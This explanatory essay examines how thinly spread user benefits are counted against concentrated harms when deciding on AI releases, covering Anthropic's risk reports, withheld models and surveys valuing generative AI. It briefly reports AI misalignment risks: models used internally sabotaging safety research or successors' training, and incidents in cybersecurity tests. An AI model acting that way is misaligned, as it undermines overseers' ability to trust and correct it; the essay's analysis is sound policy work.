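# Thinly spread benefits in the cost-benefit analysis of AI releases

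## What it means for a benefit to be spread thin

After training an AI model, a company has to decide whether to release it, to whom and in what form, and in some cases a regulator has a say too. The company can sell access through its own servers. It can let a few users in first and widen access as evidence comes in, which is called staged release. Or it can publish the model's weights, the files of numbers that make the model work. Anyone can then download them, and the company can never withdraw them.

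Whatever the company chooses, some people gain and some lose, and the gains and losses often differ in size and in how many people they affect. A typical user gains a little, such as half an hour saved on a spreadsheet or a clearer answer about a prescription. The harms that worry people most are rarer and much larger, such as a fraud that empties someone's savings or an attack that shuts down a hospital's computers. A diffuse benefit reaches many people but gives each of them little, while a concentrated harm is a large loss that falls on a few people or comes in a single event.

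One claim is that the people who decide on AI releases see concentrated harms clearly but undercount diffuse benefits, so they hold back models that would have done more good than harm. This is plausible but far from obvious, because companies profit from releases and so have good reason to talk up the benefits, and many harms are also small and widespread. Testing the claim requires some idea of what a full count would include, and economists have a standard one.

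### Adding up gains and losses

Cost-benefit analysis means adding up all the gains and losses from a choice, in one unit (usually money), to see whether the gains are larger. Governments do this routinely. US federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993, as Robinson notes in *Guidance Is Not Enough*. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026) sets out the procedure for significant public spending. Officials estimate each option's costs and benefits to society over its lifetime, in pounds where they can, and give less weight to later effects. The option's net value is its benefits minus its costs, and its benefit-cost ratio is the benefits divided by the costs, which is above 1 when the benefits are larger.

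Most effects of a decision are uncertain, so analysts work with expected values: the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of a $1 billion accident is an expected loss of $100 million. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates the expected loss from AI-enabled cyberattacks in this way. It multiplies the existing number of attack attempts by the fraction that AI adds, the chance that such an attempt succeeds, and the loss when it does. The result is about $55.9 billion for a model at the level of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and about $49.9 billion for a weaker model from before the current frontier.

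How much of that harm to attribute to releasing the stronger model depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the release. If weaker models are already in circulation, the stronger one adds only the difference, about $6 billion. Likewise, if a rival's free model would have answered the user's question equally well, the answer doesn't count as a benefit of the release. The UK government calls the counterfactual "business as usual" and requires officials to keep it on every shortlist as the benchmark. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a mathematical model of open-weight release, includes the time at which an actor would get an effective substitute anyway. It weighs a flow of benefits against misuse and a one-time penalty because nobody can recall copied weights. Anyone using the mathematical model has to supply a number for how bad a catastrophe would be.

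Almost any decision leaves somebody worse off, so a rule that allowed only changes with no losers would block nearly everything. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a looser test, which Feldman explains in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers in full and still be better off, whether or not they actually do. Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which hurt landowners and helped everyone who bought bread. He thought that whether to compensate the landowners was a political question on which an economist had no special standing.

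When analysts can express every gain and loss in money, they usually treat the Kaldor-Hicks test as a check that the total is positive. This is safe if the change leaves relative prices roughly where they were. Feldman recounts how the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that, if prices move, a change can pass the test and then undoing it can pass too. One more chatbot will hardly affect relative prices, but if AI shifts wages and prices across a whole economy, the simple sum becomes less reliable.

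### A release worth $2 each

Suppose that a release gives 100 million people a benefit worth $2 each and costs 20 people $5 million each. The benefits come to $200 million and the harms to $100 million, so the release passes a cost-benefit test with a net benefit of $100 million and a benefit-cost ratio of 2. In theory, compensation would be simple, because collecting $1 from every user would raise enough to pay each of the 20 people $5 million and still leave every user $1 ahead.

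Now suppose that the company reviews the release by recording only individual cases worth more than $1,000. The reviewers find 20 cases of harm, totaling $100 million, and no benefits. They haven't lied or miscalculated, but their method can't register a $2 gain, however many people receive it. They would have reported the same thing if each user had gained $999, for a total of $99.9 billion. The cut-off also hides small losses. If the model also wasted $3 of every user's time, the release would fail the test, and the reviewers would miss that too.

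The cut-off might be defended on the grounds that nobody notices $2. Transport economists know this argument well, since a road improvement may save each driver very little time. Riley (2010), in *Do small savings in travel time matter?*, considers the objection that adding up such savings makes little sense if drivers don't notice them or lose them again in unpredictable traffic, and answers that size does not really matter. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* (2016) acknowledges that some research finds negligible benefits from small, separate savings, but still tells analysts to value every minute equally. There is no persuasive evidence of where a threshold would lie, and, more importantly, every large change consists of many small ones. If an agency straightens ten bends, saves drivers 30 seconds at each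 and counts each saving as zero, it will value the total saving of five minutes at zero too.

Thinly spread benefits can sometimes decide whether a project is judged worthwhile. Volterra, a consultancy, estimated that HS2, the British high-speed rail project, would bring £95 billion in benefits at a cost to the government of £64 billion. About half of those benefits, £48 billion, were travel time savings. Without them, the benefit-cost ratio falls from 1.5 to 0.7.

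The result also depends heavily on the small dollar value assigned to each user's benefit, because multiplying that value by 100 million users multiplies any error in it too. The UK government asks officials to calculate "switching values", the points at which a changed assumption would stop an option from being worth the money. In the $2 example, the switching value is $1 per user. If the true benefit is 90 cents, the release fails the cost-benefit test, and no user could tell from experience which figure is right.

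The sum is also open to a moral objection, because the 20 people never get their money. Hicks (1939) anticipated this objection in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*. Hicks argued that reformers had usually made changes without compensating anyone, so progress had left behind "a roll of victims, sufficient to give all sound policy a bad name." Hicks didn't think compensation was always due, but wanted economists to consider it alongside every reform.

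Simple addition also treats a dollar as worth the same to everyone. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* instead assumes that an extra pound is worth half as much to a person who consumes twice as much (an elasticity of 1.0 for the marginal utility of consumption). Under that assumption, the release in the example fails a cost-benefit test if its users are more than twice as rich as the people it harms. Even a smaller gap would make it fail, because each dollar of a $5 million loss matters more to the person losing it than the dollar before.

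### How a benefit drops out

The $1,000 cut-off is artificial, but real decisions can lose track of a benefit in at least three ways.

A benefit may have no price in a cost-benefit analysis. In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 2026) published its economic analysis of a rule on gas turbines and announced that it would no longer put a money value on the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It argued that its earlier figures had given the public a false sense of precision, particularly where it had used one national average for the benefit of each ton of pollution avoided. The EPA still stated costs in dollars, estimating that industry would save a net $33.8 million to $87 million over eight years, at a 3 percent discount rate. It gave the change in nitrogen oxide emissions in tons, so the two figures cannot be combined into a net benefit.

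Resources for the Future objected in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* that costs are uncertain too, and that the agency spent only six lines on that uncertainty. It also pointed out that the stakes went beyond this one rule, because lower mortality from these two pollutants had provided most of the benefits of all federal regulation in recent decades. An agency spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that "not monetizing" a health impact does not mean ignoring it. That is true in principle, and the UK government likewise tells officials to weigh effects they can't price and not to choose projects on the benefit-cost ratio alone. But officials then have to remember to weigh the unpriced benefits, while the priced costs are already in the total.

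Writing on AI shows a similar imbalance. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists four kinds of benefit from open weights, but doesn't put numbers on them. They are outside scrutiny, research, wider adoption and innovation, and a broader spread of power. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, as noted above, measures the harm from cyberattacks in billions of dollars. The two documents have different purposes, and this difference alone doesn't show that anyone made a bad decision, but an official who read both would have numbers only for the harms. The benefits are hard to measure partly because many AI products are free or cheap, so sales figures miss much of their consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay.

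A benefit can also be left out of the analysis because nobody can name a person who lost it. If the company in the example withholds its model, 100 million people go without $2 each, and none of them will complain. This problem remains even when the benefit has a price. Resources for the Future gives the standard method for valuing small reductions in the risk of death. If people will pay $10 on average to cut their risk by 1 in 100,000, then 100,000 such people would together pay $1 million to prevent one expected death, though no one will ever know whose death it was.

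The classic account of how people overlook such losses is the French economist Frédéric Bastiat's 1850 essay *That Which is Seen, and That Which is Not Seen*. In its best-known example, a boy breaks a shopkeeper's window, and onlookers console the shopkeeper by asking what would become of glaziers if nobody ever broke a pane. They notice the six francs the glazier earns but overlook the shoes the shopkeeper would otherwise have bought. For Bastiat, a good economist differs from a bad one by counting the effects that have to be foreseen as well as the visible one.

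Bastiat's shoemaker isn't quite a case of a thin benefit, since one tradesman loses the whole sale. In both cases, though, the loss exists only by comparison with what would otherwise have happened. The argument doesn't favor releasing a model, because the unseen effects of a release include harms as well as benefits, and a good economist in Bastiat's sense would have to foresee both.

Finally, decision-makers may give little weight to a benefit even when it has a price and is included in the total. A board might read that the release is worth $200 million to its users and spend the whole meeting on the 20 people. This may be a bias, or the board may have carefully concluded that a ruinous loss to one person matters more than any number of $2 gains. In that case, it has counted the benefits correctly and chosen to give them less weight. More accurate measurement would help with a missing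 price, but it wouldn't change this board's mind.

### Undercounted benefits can still be too small

Benefits can be undercounted and still be smaller than the harms. Suppose that the release harms 60 people instead of 20, again at $5 million each, so the harms total $300 million. The review with the $1,000 cut-off still records none of the $200 million in benefits. Yet its advice not to release is correct, because the harms exceed even the full benefits by $100 million. Finding a missing benefit shows that the review was poor, but the decision was wrong only if the missing amount was large enough to reverse the result.

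Errors do not always run in this direction. The UK government describes over-optimism in appraisals as a proven tendency, and tells officials to correct for it by raising cost estimates and lowering benefit estimates. Its experience is with public projects, whose sponsors want approval, but a company that wants to launch a product has a similar incentive.

Claims that the benefits are larger also tend to come with conditions, which are easy to leave out when citing them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk the decision-makers will tolerate. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites that conclusion in support of openness but omits the condition about capability, even though it covers the most capable open models.

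## How AI developers weigh benefits when they decide on a release

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has committed to stating in writing whether the benefits of its work justify the risks. Its documents therefore show which benefits a developer counts when it has promised to count them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary and covers only catastrophic risks, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. The company addresses more ordinary harms elsewhere.

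Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 as version 3.0, and version 3.4 took effect on July 8. The previous policy committed the company to reducing the risks of its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now thinks such a promise could backfire, because if careful developers paused while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace of development and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. It replaced the promise with recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It also committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months.

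### The comparison Anthropic requires of itself

Under its policy, Anthropic has to set out in a Risk Report how its models could contribute to a catastrophe, what its tests found and which safeguards it has in place. It then assesses the remaining risk in absolute terms, meaning the whole risk a model poses, regardless of what other models exist. Finally, it has to explain "whether, and if so why" it believes the benefits justify the risks.

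The policy describes evidence of risk in detail but barely mentions evidence of benefit. It doesn't specify a unit or method for measuring benefits, or whose gains Anthropic has to include.

Anthropic must provide a separate benefits analysis only if it judges that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry and it defends its decision to go ahead partly on marginal risk. Marginal risk is the risk its own systems add to what already exists without them. When both conditions hold, Anthropic must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its assessment, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It must also describe any benefits of keeping its existing models or building more capable ones, such as being able to contribute to safety research and policy.

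Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve a Risk Report. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must also explicitly approve the report. The policy's changelog lists no changes to these rules between versions 3.0 and 3.4.

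Requiring little information about benefits makes some sense when risks are low. If a release has an expected loss of $1 million and benefits of between $50 million and $5 billion, a developer can approve it without a better estimate. But an estimate that rough is little help in working out how much users would lose from a six-month delay, which the policy never requires Anthropic to estimate. Anthropic has to justify the risks it takes by going ahead with a release, but it has no matching duty to explain what the public loses when it holds a model back.

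### What counted as a benefit in February 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, the first under the new policy, covers the company's activities as a whole, not a single release, and rates four threats. Anthropic considered the risk from automated AI research very low. It rated both sabotage by AI models inside important organizations and AI help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from AI help with new kinds of these weapons as low but substantially uncertain.

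The discussion of benefits takes up about four pages. Anthropic says that being among the leading developers lets it put extra effort into uses such as life sciences and healthcare, make safety practices cheap enough for competitors to copy, and inform governments and the public about AI. Its examples include discounts of 70 to 75 percent on some products for nonprofits, the more than 10,000 scientists who had used its connections to research tools in the previous 28 days, and its support for SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. It doesn't put a money value on these benefits or add them up.

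These pages don't cover small benefits to individual users, such as half an hour saved on a spreadsheet. Anthropic says it is focusing on its "differential impacts", the benefits it provides beyond those of the industry as a whole. This is a reasonable comparison, because if Claude disappeared, most of its users would presumably switch to another chatbot and lose only the difference in quality. But a small difference in quality can be worth a lot across millions of users, and Anthropic doesn't estimate that value. The benefits it does describe, such as influence on regulation, are even harder to price than saved time.

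Anthropic nevertheless concludes that its development and deployment to date "pass a societal cost-benefit test". It hasn't done such a test in the economist's sense, because it has totaled neither the costs nor the benefits and so can't subtract one from the other. The conclusion is better read as a judgment that low risks are worth taking for benefits the company considers valuable. Anthropic is fairly open about this, saying that its argument may have to rely more on the benefits section if risks rise. It also concedes that its work may speed up the whole industry in ways that are hard to analyze.

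So the verdict depends heavily on the risk ratings being right. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated research and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, given its sample size, its framing and how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. This criticism weakens the argument that a loose description of benefits was good enough, though it doesn't show that the risk was high.

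### Absolute and marginal risk

The February report gives both kinds of risk for each threat. It defines absolute risk as the level the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. The benefits section, however, counts only the benefits Anthropic adds.

A developer can count all of a release's benefits and losses, or only those that wouldn't happen without it. Using one method for benefits and the other for losses can change the answer. Suppose a model gives its users $200 million in benefits, $190 million of which they would get from a competitor's model anyway. Its expected loss is $30 million, of which $27 million would also happen anyway. The benefits exceed the expected loss whether the developer compares the totals ($200 million and $30 million) or the amounts the release adds ($10 million and $3 million). But if the developer compares the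 added benefit of $10 million with the total expected loss of $30 million, the release appears to do more harm than good.

| Benefits counted | Harms counted | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| All ($200 million) | All ($30 million) | $170 million |
| Only those added ($10 million) | Only those added ($3 million) | $7 million |
| Only those added ($10 million) | All ($30 million) | −$20 million |
| All ($200 million) | Only those added ($3 million) | $197 million |

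Only the $7 million measures what the release would change. Comparing the added benefits with all the harms makes a worthwhile release look like a bad one, and anyone who puts the absolute risk in a Risk Report next to the benefits section is making this comparison. Comparing all the benefits with only the added harms exaggerates the net benefit almost thirtyfold, which would suit a company eager to launch. In February the mismatch probably made little difference, since Anthropic thought the risks were low on either measure.

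Marginal risk became prominent in AI policy through arguments about open weights. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that critics of open models should ask about marginal risk, meaning how much danger these models add to that from existing technology, including closed models and web search. A chatbot that repeats instructions from the first page of search results adds very little. Kapoor and colleagues found that research at the time was insufficient to establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons.

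The comparison has since become more complicated, because the existing technology now includes other powerful models. If ten releases in a row each add $6 billion to the expected loss from the one before, roughly the gap between the two models in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, together they add $60 billion. Reviewers who reset the baseline every time will see only the $6 billion increases.

Suppose that five developers are deciding at the same time whether to release equally capable models. Releasing any one of them would bring the world $60 million in benefits and $100 million in expected harm, and further releases would add a little convenience and no harm. If each developer assumes that the other four will go ahead, each can correctly say that its own release does slightly more good than harm. All five release, and the world is worse off by almost $40 million. Marginal risk is still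 the right measure of what one company's decision changes, but a regulator can't use it to decide whether to restrain all five.

Anthropic's policy deals with part of this problem. The company promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when it adds little to them, and it needs the extra approval from the board and the trust when it relies on the argument that others pose similar risks. The capability condition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a different kind of limit because it depends on the model itself, not on who else has released one.

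### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August also has a section on benefits, although the risks had risen by then. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic rated all four threats as low, which was an increase for three of them. It raised the rating for misalignment, meaning models acting against their developers' intentions, partly because of recent incidents during cybersecurity tests. It also said it had become less confident about automated research, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

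Anthropic said that its models still passed the societal cost-benefit test, though this could change as they became more capable. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* goes through the benefits that the company listed this time. They include its cautious handling of Claude Mythos Preview, its refusal to allow certain uses in surveillance and autonomous weapons, its support for safety legislation, its alignment research, and the information it publishes. None of the listed benefits is given as a sum of money. Most concern the company's good conduct, and gains to ordinary users are again largely missing.

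Mowshowitz thinks that these claims have some merit but is unimpressed by the verdict: "Obviously they cannot be objective about this." The objection has become harder to dismiss since. Anthropic went public on November 19, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. (Their organization, the Center for AI Safety, led a public statement criticizing the company the day before.)

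Still, a conflict of interest doesn't show whether a particular number is too high or too low, and here there is no number to correct. Mowshowitz sees both sides of the argument and says that much depends on how Anthropic behaves in future. He also praises the company for disclosing embarrassing mistakes that it could have kept quiet, including repeated errors in training.

Outside reviewers could help, but they have mostly looked at the risks. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a full external review must cover the information about risks, the quality of the reasoning, any disagreement with key claims, and ways to reduce risk. A reviewer could use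 this scope to challenge the cost-benefit verdict, but nobody has to check whether the benefits are real or how large they are.

Anthropic writes about small gains to ordinary people in a separate document, its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). In the foreword, Daniela Amodei describes a survey of 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries, many of whom wanted more time for life outside work. A lawyer in India had started reading *Hamlet*, and a worker in Colombia had cooked with their mother instead of finishing tasks. A cost-benefit analysis can miss diffuse benefits like these. Amodei also gives figures for larger projects, reporting for example that the World Health Organization's Africa office cut the time needed to produce an Ebola situation report from as much as a full day to under an hour.

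But a company can choose its best stories, and none of these includes an estimate of how much the typical user gained or what that user would have done with a different chatbot. The stories suggest that Anthropic knows about its thinly spread benefits but hasn't measured them in a form its risk reviewers could use. That points to a gap in the analysis but not yet to a wrong decision, since Anthropic approved its main releases anyway.

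### Deciding by threshold

Other large developers have built their policies around levels of dangerous capability. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set two levels, "high" and "critical". A model at the high level needed safeguards that sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm before OpenAI could deploy it, and a model at the critical level also needed them during development. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework required a review of the case for safety before the company launched a model that had reached one of its "critical capability levels". Meta's 2025 framework also tied release to levels of risk, although Meta said it considered benefits too. None of the three frameworks included a method for estimating benefits.

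OpenAI's framework left some room for marginal risk. If a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could adjust its own requirements, provided it said so publicly and judged that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. A model's value to its users had no formal role in setting or adjusting these requirements.

Developers have good reason to leave benefits out at this stage. The people who estimate benefits usually want to launch, and if a large enough benefit can excuse a danger, they can keep looking until they find a benefit that large. A fixed limit is harder to argue with just before a release. Mowshowitz makes this point in defense of thresholds, which he thinks companies should honor even when crossing one looks harmless. He says that commitments exist for such cases and that companies in a rush should expect to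 rationalize.

A threshold can reflect benefits without anyone estimating them again for each model. With a speed limit, the police don't assess the value of each driver's journey, because the authority that set the limit has already weighed faster travel against the risk of accidents. But a threshold only reflects benefits if someone considered them when setting it. If an AI company picks a capability level by asking only what would be dangerous, it can't know whether the threshold is too strict. The threshold will also stop a model worth $10 billion to the public just as it stops one worth $1 million.

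Developers sometimes revise their thresholds. Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May 2026 and its threshold for automated AI research in July. Under the July wording, the threshold isn't met if the overall rate of progress stays constant, even if AI tools are making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of a runaway acceleration, which a steady rate wouldn't be. That may be right, but it shows that a rule that looks fixed can still depend heavily on judgment. Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, since nobody would agree to a strict rule that could never change, but he wants the bar for doing so to be much higher.

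Uncertainty makes thresholds stricter if the developer has to prove that a model is below them. In August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra, then its upcoming model, because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). As models outgrow the available tests, a developer that applies this standard will hold back more of them, including some that are safe, and users lose something with every week of delay. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how bad an attack would be and how much users would have gained from the model in that time, but a threshold is based only on the danger.

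### Two models that Anthropic held back

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card describing the abilities and risks of Claude Mythos Preview, which it called its most capable model yet. The company did not intend to release the model to the public because it had concluded that the model's cybersecurity skills made a broad release irresponsible. *The Deferral Trap*, from CPPPE at the University of Maryland, recounts the decision.

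Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic says it gave the model to a limited set of defenders through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix such flaws before anyone exploited them. It argued that models like this could threaten hospitals and the energy grid in the wrong hands. The company told Platformer (*Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*) that it had briefed senior US officials on the model's offensive and defensive abilities before the program began. On June 2, Anthropic (2026) announced it was extending Glasswing to about 150 more organizations in over fifteen countries.

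Restricting Mythos Preview withheld one diffuse benefit and produced another. Millions of people who might have used it for ordinary work couldn't, because a few might have used it to do concentrated harm, such as attacking a hospital. But when a defender repairs a flaw in a web browser, everyone who uses the browser becomes slightly safer, and almost none of them will ever hear about it. A reviewer who counted only the lost convenience would undercount the benefits of caution.

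The wait was also fairly short. By June 10, about nine weeks after the April announcement, Anthropic's home page was advertising Claude Fable 5. According to the system card (Anthropic, 2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two configurations of one newer model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. During the wait, the public had other capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 from late May.

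The cost of those nine weeks is easy to calculate, but the inputs are guesses. If 50 million people would each have gained 50 cents a week from Mythos Preview, compared with the best model they could use instead, the restriction cost them $225 million. At 5 cents a week, it cost them $22.5 million. Anthropic would have to weigh that loss against the damage attackers might have done with Mythos Preview in the same period, beyond what they could have done with other tools. A single serious attack on a power grid might outweigh the loss, but such an attack might also have been very unlikely. In explaining its decision, Anthropic described the danger and the value to defenders, but not the loss to everyone else.

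The other model has no public name. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic said it had no plans to release "Model 2", which its staff used heavily alongside Mythos 5 for coding, data generation and other work. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release. Mowshowitz offers several possible reasons for not releasing Model 2, including that it is too specialized for outsiders, too dangerous, or likely to speed up competitors. Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5.

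Model 2 still poses a risk if only Anthropic uses it. The sabotage threat Anthropic describes is mainly about models that AI companies use internally, which might tamper with safety research or with the training of their successors. The public therefore bears some of the risk from Model 2, while the direct benefits go to Anthropic. The public benefits only indirectly, through any research or later products the model helps produce.

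## Measuring what users gain

Economists have tried to replace guesses, like the 5 or 50 cents a week for Mythos Preview, with survey data. Their latest estimate is that people in the US gain $183 billion a year from AI tools as a whole, but they haven't estimated the gain from any individual release.

### Why free products barely show up in GDP

Suppose someone would pay up to $30 a month for a chatbot that costs $20. Their consumer surplus is the $10 difference. If the company makes the chatbot free, the surplus rises to $30. Gross domestic product (GDP) measures value by price, so it includes $20 a month for the chatbot in the first case and nothing in the second, even though the user is better off when it is free.

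Most people pay little or nothing for AI tools, so the difference between what the tools are worth to them and what they pay is large. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an op-ed by the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, who estimated that Americans gained about $97 billion in consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024. That year OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google together earned roughly $7 billion from it in the US. Knightley (2026), writing for the bank ING, thinks AI accounts for about a third of US GDP growth this year, but attributes this largely to the construction of data centers and power plants. Consumers still spend little on AI subscriptions.

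Official statistics can also miss gains to people who do pay. When a better product arrives at the same price, statisticians should in principle treat it as a price cut. But a common type of price index tracks each existing model's price from month to month, and AI companies tend to launch better models at about the price of the ones they surpass. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) compares this method with one that holds quality constant. Between January 2025 and July 2026, quality-adjusted prices fell about seven times as fast as the common method recorded.

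*GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) proposes a measure that adds the benefits of free and new goods to the usual accounts (the B stands for benefits). The paper estimates that including Facebook adds 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to welfare growth, and that improvements in smartphones add about 0.63 points. To calculate such figures, economists need to work out what a free product is worth to its users without a price to go by.

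### Paying people to give up AI

One solution is to ask people how much money they would want to go without the product. The smallest payment a person would take is their willingness to accept, or WTA. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) used this method in a March 2026 survey of 2,000 US adults, and kept 1,908 responses after quality checks. It excluded anyone who had never used generative AI.

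Each person said yes or no to giving up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for one sum of money. The researchers picked the sum at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500.

A single answer reveals little, since a person who turns down $50 might want $51 or $5,000. But chance decided who got which offer, so the seven groups should be similar on average, and the share of people who refuse at each amount shows how demand falls as the offer rises. The researchers fitted a smooth curve, called a logit curve, through these shares:

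P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α + β ln p)))

Here p is the offer in dollars, α sets the overall level of acceptance, and β sets how quickly acceptance rises with the offer. The formula uses the logarithm of the offer because an extra $10 matters more to someone offered $10 than to someone offered $200.

The median WTA is the offer that half of users would accept, according to the curve, and equals e^(−α/β). In March 2026 it was $11.48. The mean is the area under the curve of refusals from zero to $500, the researchers' top offer, and was $124.50 a month.

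Finally, they multiplied the mean by the number of users and by 12 months. Another survey had found that 56 percent of adults used generative AI, which comes to about 115 million of the 206 million Americans aged 18 to 64. The total, which leaves out everyone over 64, is $172 billion a year.

The same calculation for July 2025 gave $116 billion, with a mean of $98 and 99 million users. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, a web page where the team tracks its results, puts the total for July 2026 at $183 billion. All the growth since March came from new users, while the average user's valuation fell slightly.

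### How the total depends on a cap

The mean is about eleven times the median, so using the median instead reduces the March total from $172 billion to $16 billion. In the critical blog post *What AI is actually worth*, stevenc81 argues that a small number of enthusiasts have pulled the average up.

A cost-benefit analysis needs the mean because the median doesn't measure what all users would lose together. Suppose nine people would give up chatbots for nothing and a tenth person would want $1,000. The median is zero, yet the group would lose something worth $1,000. The median describes only a typical user, who in this survey would give up every AI tool for about 38 cents a day.

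The mean has a different problem, which is that the survey can't pin it down. Someone who refuses $500 might want $501 or $50,000, and the calculation counts them all at $500. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this conservative, since some of these people would presumably want more. On the fitted curve about 17.5 percent of users are in this group, and they contribute $88 of the $124.50. So roughly 70 percent of the estimated benefit belongs to about one user in six, and the researchers' choice of top offer determines how much each of them adds. (Only 12 percent of respondents actually refused $500, so the curve may be somewhat too high at that end.)

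A different cap would give a very different total. The paper doesn't report β, but a value of about 0.41 reproduces both the median and the mean and is consistent with the average effects in the paper's appendix. The table applies that value to the March 2026 curve.

| Most that any user can count for, per month | Mean per month | US total per year |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $64 | about $90 billion |
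| $500 (the researchers' cap) | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | about $200 | about $280 billion |
| $2,000 | about $320 | about $445 billion |

The mean keeps growing as the cap rises. When β is below 1, doubling a high offer cuts the share of people who refuse it by less than half, so each doubling of the cap adds more to the mean than the last. On this curve, raising the cap from $250 to $500 adds $49, from $500 to $1,000 adds $77, and from $1,000 to $2,000 adds $120. Without a cap, the mean is infinite. Nobody thinks a month of ChatGPT is worth an infinite amount, so the curve must be wrong somewhere above $500, but we can't tell where because the survey included no offers above that amount.

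The cap may also have affected the growth figures. In the slides *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, Collis gives the same $98 mean but dates it to a survey at the end of 2024, in which the top offer was $400. There, 55.9 percent of users refused $1 and 12.2 percent refused $400. Joining the shares at each offer with straight lines, and stopping at $400, gives a mean of almost exactly $98. If this is the survey that the later paper dates to July 2025, part of the rise to $124.50 comes from raising the cap. With a $400 cap, the March 2026 mean would be about $106, an increase of 8 percent instead of 27.

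The claim that AI's benefits are thinly spread depends as much on how they are distributed as on their total. Many people would barely miss these tools, while a minority say they would miss them a great deal. How often people use AI is the strongest predictor of their answer, and regular users' median answer is about $37 a month higher than infrequent users'. A delay that most people wouldn't notice could therefore be a real loss to a few million others, who are easier to identify than the people who gain $2 each in the earlier example.

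### Can the answers be trusted?

Nobody in these surveys had to give up anything, so respondents lost nothing by refusing $100. Economists call the resulting error hypothetical bias. Collis reports that valuations of Facebook were 3.5 times as high when researchers used real stakes instead of hypothetical ones, so the bias can lower an estimate rather than inflate it. It isn't known whether the same is true of chatbots. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that any bias probably affects all of their surveys, which would make changes over time more reliable than the totals.

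A second difficulty is that people usually want more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. stevenc81 cites a 2002 review that found an average ratio of about 7 to 1 across many goods. Dividing the March figures by seven gives about $18 a month per user, or roughly $25 billion a year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues defend willingness to accept (WTA) as the correct measure for things people already have, and economists generally agree. It is therefore the natural measure of the loss if a regulator orders a popular model off the market. But users don't yet have an unreleased model, so when a developer postpones a launch, the amount they would have paid for it is arguably a better guide to what they miss. A WTA figure may therefore be right for AI tools as a whole but too high for valuing a delay.

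stevenc81 also points to what people do with their own money. Of about 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, only around 50 million paid for a subscription, although the cheapest cost $20 a month. If people really valued chatbots at $124.50, the argument goes, far more of them would pay. But a person who turns down a subscription keeps the free version. Their choice shows that the upgrade is worth less than $20 to them, which is compatible with valuing chatbots as a whole at much more. It's also what one would expect from a survey in which more than half of users would give up AI for $20.

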